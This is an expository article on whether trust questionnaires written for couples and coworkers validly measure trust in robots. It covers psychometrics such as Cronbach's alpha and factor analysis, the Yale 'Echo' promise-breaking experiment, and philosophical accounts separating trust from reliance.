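# Measuring Trust in Robots with Questionnaires Made for Trust Between People

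## What do trust questionnaires measure between people?

Human–robot trust is the trust that people place in the robots they work with, live with or meet. Researchers in human–robot interaction, a field that draws on engineering and psychology, study it largely for practical reasons. People may rely on a machine where it fails if they trust it too much, or leave a useful one unused if they trust it too little. Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it, most often from a questionnaire. Psychologists wrote questionnaires about trust in people long before there was much need for ones about robots. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) dates the wide use of such scales to the 1970s and 1980s. Many robot researchers adapt these questionnaires by taking statements about a spouse, a colleague or a manager and replacing the person with "the robot".

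In a Yale University experiment reported in *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati had 82 people play a shooting game on tablets, each against a small humanoid robot named Echo. Before the third of ten one-minute rounds, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it in that round. Echo either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or cheered at the frozen ship, and after the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. After the game, the players filled in the Dyadic Trust Scale (DTS), eight statements that Larzelere and Huston published in 1980 for people in close relationships. One originally read, "My partner is truly sincere in his (her) promises." On a scale from 1 to 7, players who heard Echo say it had hit the wrong button and then apologise rated it 3.54 on average, compared with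 2.88 among those who heard it cheer and then apologise.

Larzelere and Huston wrote the eight statements for spouses and partners. To interpret a robot's score of 3.54 out of 7, we need to know what the statements measure in those relationships.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Sebo and colleagues use a definition of trust from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Monitoring can remove the need for trust, as when a shopkeeper watches the till all day instead of relying on the assistant. Kohn and colleagues make the same point about machines, arguing that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control replace trust.

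Mayer and colleagues also placed trust in a sequence. It begins with the truster's propensity, a stable readiness to trust others in general. Next come beliefs about the particular other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the thing in question, benevolence is goodwill towards the truster, and integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Trust itself, the willingness, grows out of these beliefs. Whether it leads to trusting behaviour, or "risk-taking in relationship", depends on how large a risk the truster sees in the situation. The outcome then influences the beliefs. Only one of the model's six components is trust, as Kohn and colleagues point out, and researchers who set out to measure trust often measure one of the others instead.

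In a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Sebo and colleagues took as their model, people watched a job interview with an accountant accused of misfiling a client's taxes. Some heard that the candidate had not known the relevant tax code, a failure of ability, while others heard that the candidate had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. People would question the benevolence of an accountant who knew the code and followed the law but did not care whether the client overpaid.

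People give more weight to positive evidence when judging competence and to negative evidence when judging integrity. A mathematician who has solved a very hard problem still seems great after making a mistake in addition, but a student who cheats in one exam gets little credit for taking the others honestly. Questionnaires about honesty and skill may therefore give quite different results after the same event.

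People's beliefs and behaviour also don't always match. In the Yale game, 60 per cent of the players who heard Echo cheer and then deny everything froze the robot's ship at their first opportunity, at least twice the share in any other group. Yet their DTS ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups', so neither measure could have replaced the other. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the players retaliated on impulse but reflected when they filled in the questionnaire.

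Reliance differs from all of these. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work or behave as expected, whatever its motives, as people do with bridges and alarm clocks. Philosophers usually require more for trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is uncontroversial that the truster must accept a risk, especially the risk of betrayal, be inclined to expect the best of the other, and believe the other competent in certain respects. Philosophers dispute whether the truster must also credit the other with a certain kind of motive. Someone who oversleeps because an alarm clock broke will be annoyed, but if the cause was a friend who forgot a promise to call, they may also feel let down in a way that would make no sense towards a clock. The next section covers whether a robot is more like the clock or the friend in this respect.

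Some researchers in human–robot interaction sort the qualities behind trust into two groups, which can be called performance trust and moral trust. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) records the definition of trust used in one questionnaire of this kind, in which a person accepts vulnerability because they expect some mix of performance (ability and reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence). The older scales for couples are spread very unevenly across the two groups.

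### How a set of statements becomes a score

A trust scale is a list of statements, called items, about a particular person or thing, called the referent. The respondent rates how much they agree with each item. The DTS has eight items rated from 1 to 7, so the ratings can be added to give a total between 8 and 56 or, as in the Yale study, averaged to give a score between 1 and 7.

Some items are worded so that agreement indicates distrust, such as a statement that the partner puts their own interests first. The researcher reverses the answers to these items before adding up the score, which on a seven-point scale means subtracting each answer from 8. Reverse-scored items guard against people who agree with everything. Three of the eight DTS items are reverse-scored. A respondent who ticks 6 for every item gets 30 points for the five favourable items and only 6 for the three unfavourable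 ones, a total of 36. A consistently trusting respondent who ticks 6 for the favourable items and 2 for the unfavourable ones gets 48.

Researchers then check whether the items hang together, usually with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form the formula is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Eight items with an average correlation of .50 have an alpha of .89, which most researchers would call very good. A common rule of thumb accepts anything above .70.

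Alpha increases with the number of items and their average correlation. Because it uses only the average, very different patterns of correlation can produce the same value. For example, a scale might have four items about punctuality and four about kindness. If items on the same topic correlate at .70 and items on different topics do not correlate at all, the average over all 28 pairs is .30 and alpha is .77. The scale meets the usual standard even though it measures two unrelated things. If items on different topics correlate at .30 instead, alpha is .88.

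Researchers usually use factor analysis to check whether a questionnaire's items measure one thing or several. A factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from items whose answers rise and fall together. An item's loading is a number, normally between −1 and 1, that shows how closely the item follows the factor. *Adapting the dyadic trust scale for the Chinese context* studied two samples of 204 and 377 people and found that the DTS items separated into two factors, which the researchers named Faith and Security. The final seven-item scale had high internal consistency despite the two factors.

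Factor analysis can only sort the items included in a questionnaire. Vaughn (2011), in *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, gave 605 people a well-known trust scale for couples and recovered its three published factors. Adding the items of a second questionnaire produced a fourth factor, which Vaughn named Benevolence. Likewise, a scale without items about ability cannot yield an ability factor.

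Factor loadings also don't show what a factor measures. Items might correlate because they all measure trust, or because they all measure how happy people are with their partners. In the Chinese samples, the DTS total correlated at .69 with a measure of relationship satisfaction. That much overlap is expected, since people who trust their partners tend to be happier with them, but it means that much of the score could reflect either trust or satisfaction. The only way to decide is to compare the wording of the items with a definition of trust. The HRI Scale Database's checklist for judging a scale includes whether the researchers defined the construct and whether the final items capture it as defined.

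### The Dyadic Trust Scale and the missing competence

Earlier questionnaires, such as Rotter's (1967), measured how much a person trusts people in general. Larzelere and Huston wanted to measure dyadic trust, the trust a person has in one particular partner. According to *Validation of the Polish version of the Dyadic Trust Scale* (Woźniak, Cieślak and Janicka, 2025), they based their scale on two attributes, benevolence and honesty. Benevolence concerns whether the partner seeks personal gain or the greatest joint gain. Honesty concerns how far the person believes what the partner says about future actions and intentions. The more the person believes in both, the greater the trust. Larzelere and Huston intended the scale to measure a single factor and so give a single total score.

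Competence is not part of that definition and hardly appears in the items. The table lists the eight items in paraphrase, the quality each most plainly concerns, and the loading Woźniak and colleagues obtained for each from 104 Polish respondents.

| Item | Statement in paraphrase | Quality | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner mainly cares about own welfare (reversed) | Benevolence | .286 |
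| 2 | At times I cannot trust my partner (reversed) | Trust in general | .492 |
| 3 | Partner is perfectly honest with me | Honesty | .788 |
| 4 | I can trust my partner completely | Trust in general | .838 |
| 5 | Partner makes promises sincerely | Honesty | .818 |
| 6 | Partner shows me too little consideration (reversed) | Benevolence | .061 |
| 7 | Partner treats me fairly | Integrity | .812 |
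| 8 | I can count on my partner's help | Benevolence, some reliability | .756 |

Item 8 comes closest to measuring performance, since people can't count on a partner who means well but never manages to help. Items 2 and 4 are broad enough that a respondent might think of competence while answering. Otherwise the scale offers no way to record that a partner is kind and truthful but incompetent. This is reasonable for spouses, because few people end a marriage over a lack of technical skill, but it is a serious gap for robots. According to Sebo and colleagues, most research on human–robot trust has dealt with competence or performance, so the DTS mainly measures the side of trust that robot researchers have studied least. A robot's DTS score is therefore not evidence of whether people trust its abilities or would let it drive.

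In Mayer's terms, most of the items concern perceptions of trustworthiness. Items 2 and 4 concern trust, and no item mentions anything the respondent would be willing to risk. The Yale results fit this reading, since players who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them gave lower DTS ratings (correlation of −.56).

In the Polish adaptation, Woźniak and colleagues kept only items with a loading of at least .50, which removed items 1, 2 and 6, the three reverse-scored items. Respondents may have trouble with unfavourable statements, or a lack of consideration may be distinct from dishonesty, but the loadings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Either way, the shortened scale has lost its two plainest items on benevolence. The Chinese researchers also removed item 1, because it loaded weakly and worsened the fit of their model. Two adaptations in unrelated languages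 have thus dropped the statement about selfishness, which ought to be central under Larzelere and Huston's definition.

The five remaining Polish items correlate strongly with one another. Their alpha is .89, which implies an average correlation of about .62. However, the evidence comes from 208 people, four fifths of them women, and one standard index of fit was poor (an RMSEA of 0.12, where smaller is better).

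Researchers were already changing the referent before they applied these questionnaires to robots. Woźniak and colleagues mention a Canadian adaptation for same-sex couples and a Turkish one, from 2008, in which hotel employees rated their managers. A manager is very different from a spouse, but can still lie, play favourites or take an employee's side, so the items keep a recognisable meaning.

### Predictability, dependability and faith

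In 1982, two years after the DTS, Johnson-George and Swap published the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, which also measures trust in one particular person. Researchers who study couples have mostly preferred the 1985 scale by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, which Campbell and Camanto, in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, call arguably the most widely accepted and used.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna started with a theory of three kinds of belief about a partner. Predictability concerns whether the partner behaves consistently from day to day. Dependability concerns the partner's character, which people infer from evidence that the partner is honest, caring and reliable. Faith goes beyond the evidence, because past conduct can't settle how a partner will act in circumstances that neither person has met before, and at some point a person has to take a risk. The abstract of the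 original paper, *Trust in close relationships*, links all three to the motives that people attribute to their partners.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) wrote 26 items for the *Trust Scale* and used factor analysis to cut them to 17, of which seven measure faith, five dependability and five predictability. Respondents rate each item from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). One predictability item reads "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." One dependability item concerns keeping promises. For one faith item, respondents consider an important decision in a situation the couple has never encountered and rate the statement "I know my partner will be concerned about my welfare."

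This scale covers more of performance trust than the DTS does, because consistency is part of being reliable. But it leaves out skill, since a partner who does a task badly every time is still predictable.

The original evidence was thin. PsyToolkit, a free online collection of psychological tests, gives the sample as 47 couples, and Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, now calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. There is also a problem of wording. In the circulating copy of the scale, four of the five predictability items are unfavourable statements, and every dependability and faith item is favourable. Some of what looks like a predictability factor could simply be the way people respond to unfavourable statements, the same difficulty as in the Polish DTS. (PsyToolkit warns that online copies assign some items to different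 subscales from the paper, so the exact count may differ in the original.)

Later studies found more support for the three factors. Vaughn found them in data from 605 people. Campbell and Camanto tested all 26 original items in a large sample. They found the same three factors, with a slightly different selection of 17 items, plus a general factor common to the whole set. The general factor justifies a single total score, and the three specific factors explain why two people with the same total may trust their partners in different ways.

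In the 1985 data, faith correlated more strongly with love and happiness than the other two did, and it alone was associated with the belief that the partner was in the relationship for its own sake. This may mean that faith captures the core of trust between intimates, or that the faith items partly measure love. Rempel argues that trust and satisfaction are highly correlated but distinct, because in a later study of 35 couples, high-, medium- and low-trust partners still explained each other's behaviour differently after the researchers controlled for satisfaction.

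Rempel also defines trust much more broadly than Mayer and colleagues. Under the 1985 definition, trust is an expectation held with some level of confidence, so any questionnaire that measures confidence in a future outcome measures trust. Almost anything can then be trusted, and Rempel's own examples include computers and self-driving cars. But people can also be quite confident that an enemy will harm them. Rempel concedes that hardly anyone would call this trust, and labels it distrust. This concession matters for robots because it brings the other party's intentions back into a definition that had seemed to leave them out.

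### What the statements take for granted

All these items were easy to write because their writers could assume that the partner was human and, most obviously, had motives. Selfishness, sincerity and concern for someone's welfare are all about what a person wants or means. In a two-year study, Miller and Rempel found that the motives people read into a conflict explained later changes in trust better than the course of the conflict did. People who could credit a partner with good motives, even after the partner had behaved badly, tended to trust more two years later.

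Many of the items also assume a shared history. A respondent can say that a partner "has proven to be trustworthy" only if the partner has had time to prove it, and Echo's players had known the robot for less than fifteen minutes. History also seems to change how people react to disappointment. Holmes and Rempel asked some couples to recall a time when their partner had let them down, and then to discuss a current problem. Among high-trust couples, those who recalled a letdown reacted more positively than those who had recalled something pleasant or nothing in particular. They apparently saw the letdown as one episode in a longer and better history.

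Yet people do not need much history together to give a high score. Campbell and Camanto compared 387 people in relationships of less than six months with 460 in relationships of more than five years. Both groups reported high trust, and the newer couples reported slightly more. The factor structure was the same in both groups, which is a first requirement for comparing their scores and is much harder to meet when one partner is a machine. Campbell and Camanto propose that the score reflects how comfortable people are with their present vulnerability, not how much they have at stake, which is far greater for a couple with a mortgage and children than for a new couple. If they are right, a 6 out of 7 can stand for very different depths of trust even between people. Not all groups report high trust, however. The Polish respondents, all of whom had been with their partners for at least a year,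 averaged about 21 out of 35 on the five-item DTS, barely above the midpoint of 20.

The last assumption is that the partner can betray. Rempel observes that infidelity, violence or a callously broken confidence can destroy in one act trust that took years to build, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-respect among the things a person may lose when betrayed by someone they trusted. One dependability item describes a partner who has an opportunity to cheat and no chance of being caught, and respondents rate how certain they are that the partner would not do it. To answer, they have to imagine someone who could gain by disloyalty and get away with it, but who chooses to stay loyal.

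## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

Most philosophers of trust distinguish it from reliance by the possibility of betrayal. The idea goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. One of Baier's examples is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they had depended on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them.

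Baier defines trust as reliance on another's goodwill towards oneself. People can also rely on someone's fear, greed or routine, sometimes more confidently than on goodwill, but that isn't trust. Baier imagines shoppers who have learned that somebody poisoned food in the local shop. They may keep buying food there because they expect new security guards to frighten off poisoners, although they no longer trust the people around them. One purchase can also involve both attitudes, because shoppers may rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profit while trusting the shopkeeper to want customers unharmed.

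### From goodwill to commitment

Philosophers soon found counterexamples to the idea that trust means relying on someone's goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that patients may trust a doctor for professionalism alone, so trust does not seem to require an expectation of goodwill. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's kindness without trusting the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the alternative accounts philosophers have proposed.

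Richard Holton argued that to trust people is to rely on them while taking the "participant stance" towards them, an attitude that involves treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Katherine Hawley objected that people take this stance in many situations that have nothing to do with trust. Someone whose partner cooks every evening may rely on the partner to make dinner and regard them as responsible for their actions, yet have no grounds for feeling betrayed if there is no dinner one evening.

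Karen Jones at first kept goodwill as a requirement for trust and added that the trusted person must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Jones later dropped goodwill because defining it broadly enough to cover every case made it a "meaningless catchall". Jones kept the requirement of responsiveness, which means that a trustworthy person takes the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. They may act out of love, duty or conscientiousness, but indifference and ill will are ruled out, since an indifferent person would not see being counted on as a reason.

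Hawley's proposal explains the missing dinner. In her view, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The cook never committed to making dinner every night. Commitments can be implicit, can come with a job, and need not be the person's reason for acting. Andrew Kirton replied with the case of an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the sailor trusted them to ignore it because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The sailor felt betrayed when the rescuers kept their commitment.

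Philosophers have not settled on any of these accounts, but each can supply the first premise of the same argument about robots:

1. To trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, their responsiveness or their commitments.
2. A robot has no goodwill, responsiveness or commitments.
3. So people can rely on a robot, but they cannot trust it.

"Cannot trust" can mean either that trust is impossible or that it is a mistake. People trust swindlers, who have no goodwill towards them. Their trust is misplaced, but it is still trust, because a person can depend on goodwill that does not exist. A robot's lack of goodwill therefore doesn't prevent trust either. The premises do support the conclusion that trust in a robot is always a mistake, but this concerns whether robots deserve trust and leaves open what people feel towards them.

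### The argument applied to machines

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley contrasts a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts the doctor of fifteen years to relieve a worsening pain. Hatherley sees dependence on diagnostic AI as reliance, like the burglar's. The AI has no motivation, and if it misses a fatal illness, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley likens trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise, and quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin: "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". Hardin applied this even to an automaton built to serve its user's interests.

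Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion after reviewing the main theories of trust. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction about behaviour. AI meets their requirements, because people can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But Ryan argues that a prediction that ignores motives is only reliance. Female employees who know that a sexist employer treats them well only for fear of sanctions can predict decent treatment, but they have no trust for the employer to betray. Affective accounts require goodwill, and AI feels nothing, so it can't care about what people entrust to it. Normative accounts require a trustee whom people can hold responsible, and Ryan thinks that blaming the machine would excuse its makers.

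Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. A robot that runs on a general-purpose model fits that description less well, and Ryan's remark that AI gives only "pre-defined" emotional responses is now dated. The point about feeling does not depend on that remark, because a machine could improvise everything it says without caring about anyone.

One of Ryan's cases comes from Herman Tavani, who imagined a robot chauffeur refusing to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the programming left the robot no choice. Ryan calls it misplaced trust, which implies that a passenger can trust the robot, in the psychological sense, and be wrong to do so. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani is more generous than Ryan, concluding that trust between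 people and artificial agents is possible but comes in several levels.

Robot researchers also distinguish trust from reliance, but they usually mean that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour it may lead to. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026), a paper on decisions made with AI, follows this engineering tradition, in which trust is one of the things that determine whether people rely on a system. An engineer and a philosopher can therefore agree that trust is not reliance and still disagree about whether anyone trusts a robot.

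Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, bring the philosophical and sociological objections into research on human–robot interaction. They name four conditions for trust between people: the commitment is mutual, the other party could betray, the truster defers to the other's judgement, and both can make claims about how the other ought to behave. An encounter with a robot meets none of them, so a sociologist could accuse robot researchers of a "category error".

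These conditions are stricter than Baier's. Baier allows for trust that the trusted person knows nothing about, which can hardly be mutual. Wacquez and colleagues hold that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm, so a friend who forgot to make a promised call would not have betrayed anyone. Trust in robots fails these conditions, but so do many ordinary cases of trust between people. Wacquez and colleagues go on to recommend a broader idea of trust, as a way of engaging with a situation before reflecting on it, which can extend to machines.

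### Can a robot have a commitment?

The claim that present robots lack goodwill is hard to dispute. Whether they can respond to trust is a little less clear, since a robot can slow down when someone leans on it. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that animals and institutions could be responsive to trust but that narrow AI systems cannot, and *Can robots be trustworthy?* treats the responsiveness of social robots as a simulation. Jones's account supports both views, because it requires the trusted party to see someone's dependence as a reason to act, and a robot can adjust its speed to the weight on its arm without seeing reasons.

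Commitments are harder to rule out for robots, because Hawley does not require a particular motive. Echo, the robot in the Yale game, made and broke a commitment if saying the words of a promise is enough, but not if the speaker must also be answerable for them. On the second view, the argument depends on responsibility, as it does in the normative part of Ryan's case.

Simion and Kelp try to explain trustworthiness without requiring goodwill or blame. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes their account, on which trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and an AI system's obligations derive from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, others from a history of successful performance. Goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. On this account, a hospital delivery robot ought to bring medicines to the right ward and is trustworthy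 if it is strongly disposed to do so.

This "ought" is weaker than the one that holds between people. A smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke, but nobody thinks that a silent one has wronged the household. On Simion and Kelp's account, a robot can still fail to meet a standard, rather than just fail to behave as predicted. But calling a robot trustworthy in that sense doesn't imply that it is honest or kind, and most of the questionnaire statements written for couples are about those qualities.

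### Trust that needs no motive

Other philosophers reject the first premise and say that trust is not only about motives. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. A walker who tests every step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. On firm ground, the same walker trusts it and thinks about other things. Climbers also trust their ropes, and they feel something stronger than disappointment when a rope turns out to be bad.

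Nguyen explains that reaction by arguing that people build the things they trust into their own activity, so a rope that gives way feels like a failing memory or a shaking hand. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the kind that people direct at other agents, and does not suggest that anyone could morally reproach a rope. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also holds that people really do trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects, the environment and one's own senses, which comes before any justified belief about them. Coliva denies that trust consists of reliance with goodwill or commitment added.

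Neighbours who set their day by Kant and never think to check a clock trust him in Nguyen's sense but only rely on him in Baier's. Nguyen therefore gives good reason to say that people can trust robots, but not in the sense that matters for a questionnaire about a spouse. A rating of a robot's sincerity does not measure how rarely someone checks its work. To measure the unquestioning attitude, researchers would have to ask whether people double-check the robot's work or worry about it, and asking would itself prompt some of the questioning that this kind of trust excludes.

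Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* leaves out psychology altogether. It models "e-trust", which arises in digital settings between the artificial agents of a distributed system, and assumes an idealised rational agent with no feelings about the others. In later work, Taddeo describes trust as a property of relations that changes how they proceed. For example, if Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop is closed and Bob trusts her, he looks for another shop without walking over to check. Nothing in this description requires Alice to be human. But Ryan's objection to rational accounts applies here too, since Bob might skip the walk because Alice is kind or because she is usually right. Rating Alice's honesty and benevolence is meant to distinguish these two reasons.

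One compromise is to accept two concepts of trust. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025), a paper on diabetes apps, separates trust among humans from trust between humans and AI, but says both share a core of reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and risk or vulnerability. This answers the complaint that speaking of trust in machines treats them as human. It also implies that a questionnaire about trust between people applies to machines only where its statements concern that shared core.

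### Robots that appear to be someone

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts from social life instead of the individual who trusts. In his view, people mostly already trust those they live among, without having decided to, and robots may enter these relations too. Robots do not meet the usual criteria for trust, but they can support a "quasi trust" in so far as they appear to people as social others (quoted in Ryan), so how they appear matters more than what they are.

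Ryan replies that quasi-trust is misplaced trust, and that it deceives people about what the machine can do. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, describes how the deception could work. Among humans, displays of certain emotions are a reliable sign of trustworthiness, and people have learned to read them. Some AI systems designed for social interaction also produce these displays, so people infer trustworthiness without the usual grounds for it. Coeckelbergh and Masotti both expect people to respond to appearances, but they differ over whether the response is an error.

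Jakob Thrane Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, questions why it should matter whether medical AI can be trusted or only relied on. Mainz notes that Coeckelbergh's account would allow medical AI to be trustworthy, but that even if the account is wrong, patients mostly care whether the system is accurate and consistent. Criticising the system for being untrustworthy is like criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. This argument seems right for software that reads scans, but it is less convincing for a robot that looks after a frail person at home.

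Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, distinguish rational, motivational and intimate trust. They argue that care robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and at a "thin" motivational level, but that people cannot have the intimate relationships with them that some care requires, especially care for highly dependent people. Trust scales for couples were made for intimate relationships, which Llorca Albareda and colleagues think people cannot have with robots.

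### Trusting the makers

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really mean that they trust its makers. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls trust in AI a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Similarly, Sanford Goldberg says that when a phone fails, people feel betrayed by the company. Ryan applies the idea to the auction site eBay, whose users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. As with Baier's shopkeeper, a family may rely on a robot manufacturer's fear of lawsuits and also trust it to want their children unharmed.

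This view preserves everything that Baier, Jones and Hawley require, because manufacturers employ people who can have goodwill and can make and break commitments. It also points to something that robot researchers have neglected. As Wacquez and colleagues observe, institutions design, build and deploy robots, and studies of social robots almost never ask whether people trust those institutions. (Lee and See's model of trust in automation, which the next section covers, does bring in the designers' intentions, under the heading of "purpose".)

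Nguyen has two replies. The first is that some systems have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them, so confidence in the makers cannot fully explain confidence in the system. The second is that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wonders whether that rope is still sound after all the falls it has held, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, a household might admire a company but distrust one of its robots that keeps dropping plates. Llorca Albareda and colleagues propose a middle position, in which the object of trust is a team of humans and robots. Ryan would object to this too, on the grounds that mixing people and machines in one network does not turn reliance on the machines into trust.

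When a questionnaire item names a robot, the respondent may be rating a company instead. In the Yale study, researchers had programmed Echo to break its promise. A player who thought of this could reasonably have given Echo a low rating for sincerity, or decided that Echo wasn't responsible at all. Some participants do mention programmers unprompted, as discussed in a later section.

### Three questions about a robot's goodwill

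Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether a robot has goodwill, whether people believe it does, and whether people react as if it did.

A questionnaire measures what people believe about a robot, so it cannot establish whether the robot has goodwill. Even if a thousand people rated Echo as perfectly sincere, Echo might have no intentions that could be sincere. Whether it does depends on how Echo works and on what sincerity requires, which are questions for engineers and philosophers.

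A questionnaire can show whether people believe in a robot's goodwill, provided they take the words literally, which is a big assumption. A respondent who gives a robot 6 out of 7 for making promises sincerely may think that it has honest intentions. But the same 6 could mean that what the robot said has always turned out to be true, that the manufacturer seems honest, or that the respondent is playing along with the idea of a robot that promises things. To tell these apart, the researcher has to ask respondents what they meant.

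Reactions include both feelings and conduct, and a questionnaire records only what people notice and are willing to report. It can miss a reaction such as the Yale players' apparent revenge on Echo. According to Wacquez and colleagues, several studies have found that people expect proper conduct from robots and can respond to a robot that violates those expectations much as they would to a person. Many of the experiments, however, used tightly scripted scenarios, often in online videos.

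Even if a robot cannot have goodwill, people can believe that it does, just as they can believe in a swindler's. They can also feel betrayed without holding that belief. People who feel betrayed by the ground in an earthquake don't suppose that it meant well, so anger at a robot is not by itself evidence that the angry person thinks it has motives. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) calls this trust without trustworthiness: people can develop something resembling interpersonal trust in a robot that lacks what it would need to deserve it. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because harm could follow and it would be difficult to say who was responsible. This advice makes sense only if people are able to trust them.

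Researchers who give people a questionnaire about a robot's honesty are therefore not necessarily making a category error. A survey can measure belief in ghosts whether or not ghosts exist. But surveys about ghosts let people answer that ghosts don't exist, while trust scales rarely let people answer that a robot can be neither honest nor dishonest. The 2025 paper argues that robots seem to lack the properties needed to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A respondent who agrees, and who has to rate a robot's sincerity from 1 to 7, might choose 1 because they think sincerity doesn't apply to robots, and the researcher would count that person among those who think the robot is dishonest.

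## Does trust in machines have the same components as trust in people?

A questionnaire made for couples is based on the assumption that trust consists of beliefs about a partner's honesty, consistency and goodwill. These beliefs may combine differently, or not at all, when the partner is a machine. Researchers faced this problem long before robots like Echo existed, when they studied why people relied on faulty automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

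### From couples to control rooms

In 1987 Muir, who studied how operators work with automated systems, proposed a theory of trust in machines that drew on two accounts of trust between people. One was Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's theory of predictability, dependability and faith. The other was by the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will perform their roles competently, and that those with a duty of care will put others' interests before their own.

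Muir turned these ideas into a short questionnaire about machines. Razin and Feigh's review of questionnaires on trust in technology, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023), describes it as nine questions that people answer after using a system. The questions cover Rempel's three beliefs, along with competence, responsibility, reliability and overall trust.

Some of the words changed meaning when they were applied to machines. Rempel's faith concerns a partner's care for one's welfare, while Muir's is confidence that the machine will keep working in future conditions. An operator can have strong faith of Muir's kind in a pump without believing that it cares about anyone. Razin and Feigh conclude that the questionnaire actually measures trust in capability.

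Muir and Moray's experiments, published in 1996, support the same conclusion. Small groups of operators ran a simulated process plant and rated their trust in its automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

Muir had also expected trust in machines to develop in the order that Rempel and colleagues proposed for couples, from predictability through dependability to faith. The operators' trust developed in the opposite order, with faith mattering most at the start. Lee and See explain that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen it do much, which gave them grounds for faith before they had a record to judge. People in temporary teams similarly have to trust colleagues they have just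 met. The reversed order may therefore depend more on how the relationship began than on the partner being a machine.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how well and reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it exists and whether people are using it as the designer intended. They match each kind to components in earlier theories of trust between people.

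| Lee and See | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues | Barber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Predictability | Competence |
| Process | Integrity | Dependability | Persistence |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Faith | Fiduciary responsibility |

Performance in a machine closely matches ability in a person. Passengers want to know whether an autopilot can land the plane, just as they do with a pilot, and a good record is evidence in both cases. Predictability matches performance less well because it leaves out skill. Lee and See also classify predictability inconsistently, putting it under performance for Rempel's theory and under process for an older one.

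Integrity and process are less alike. Lee and See connect them by pointing out that in both cases people move from counting single successes to judging the agent itself, and come to think that a colleague has sound principles or that an autopilot has a sound method. Lee and See add that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand. But understanding how something works is different from thinking it has principles. Most patients may believe a surgeon is honest even though they cannot follow the surgeon's reasoning. An engineer can understand every line of a lift's control program without finding it honest or dishonest.

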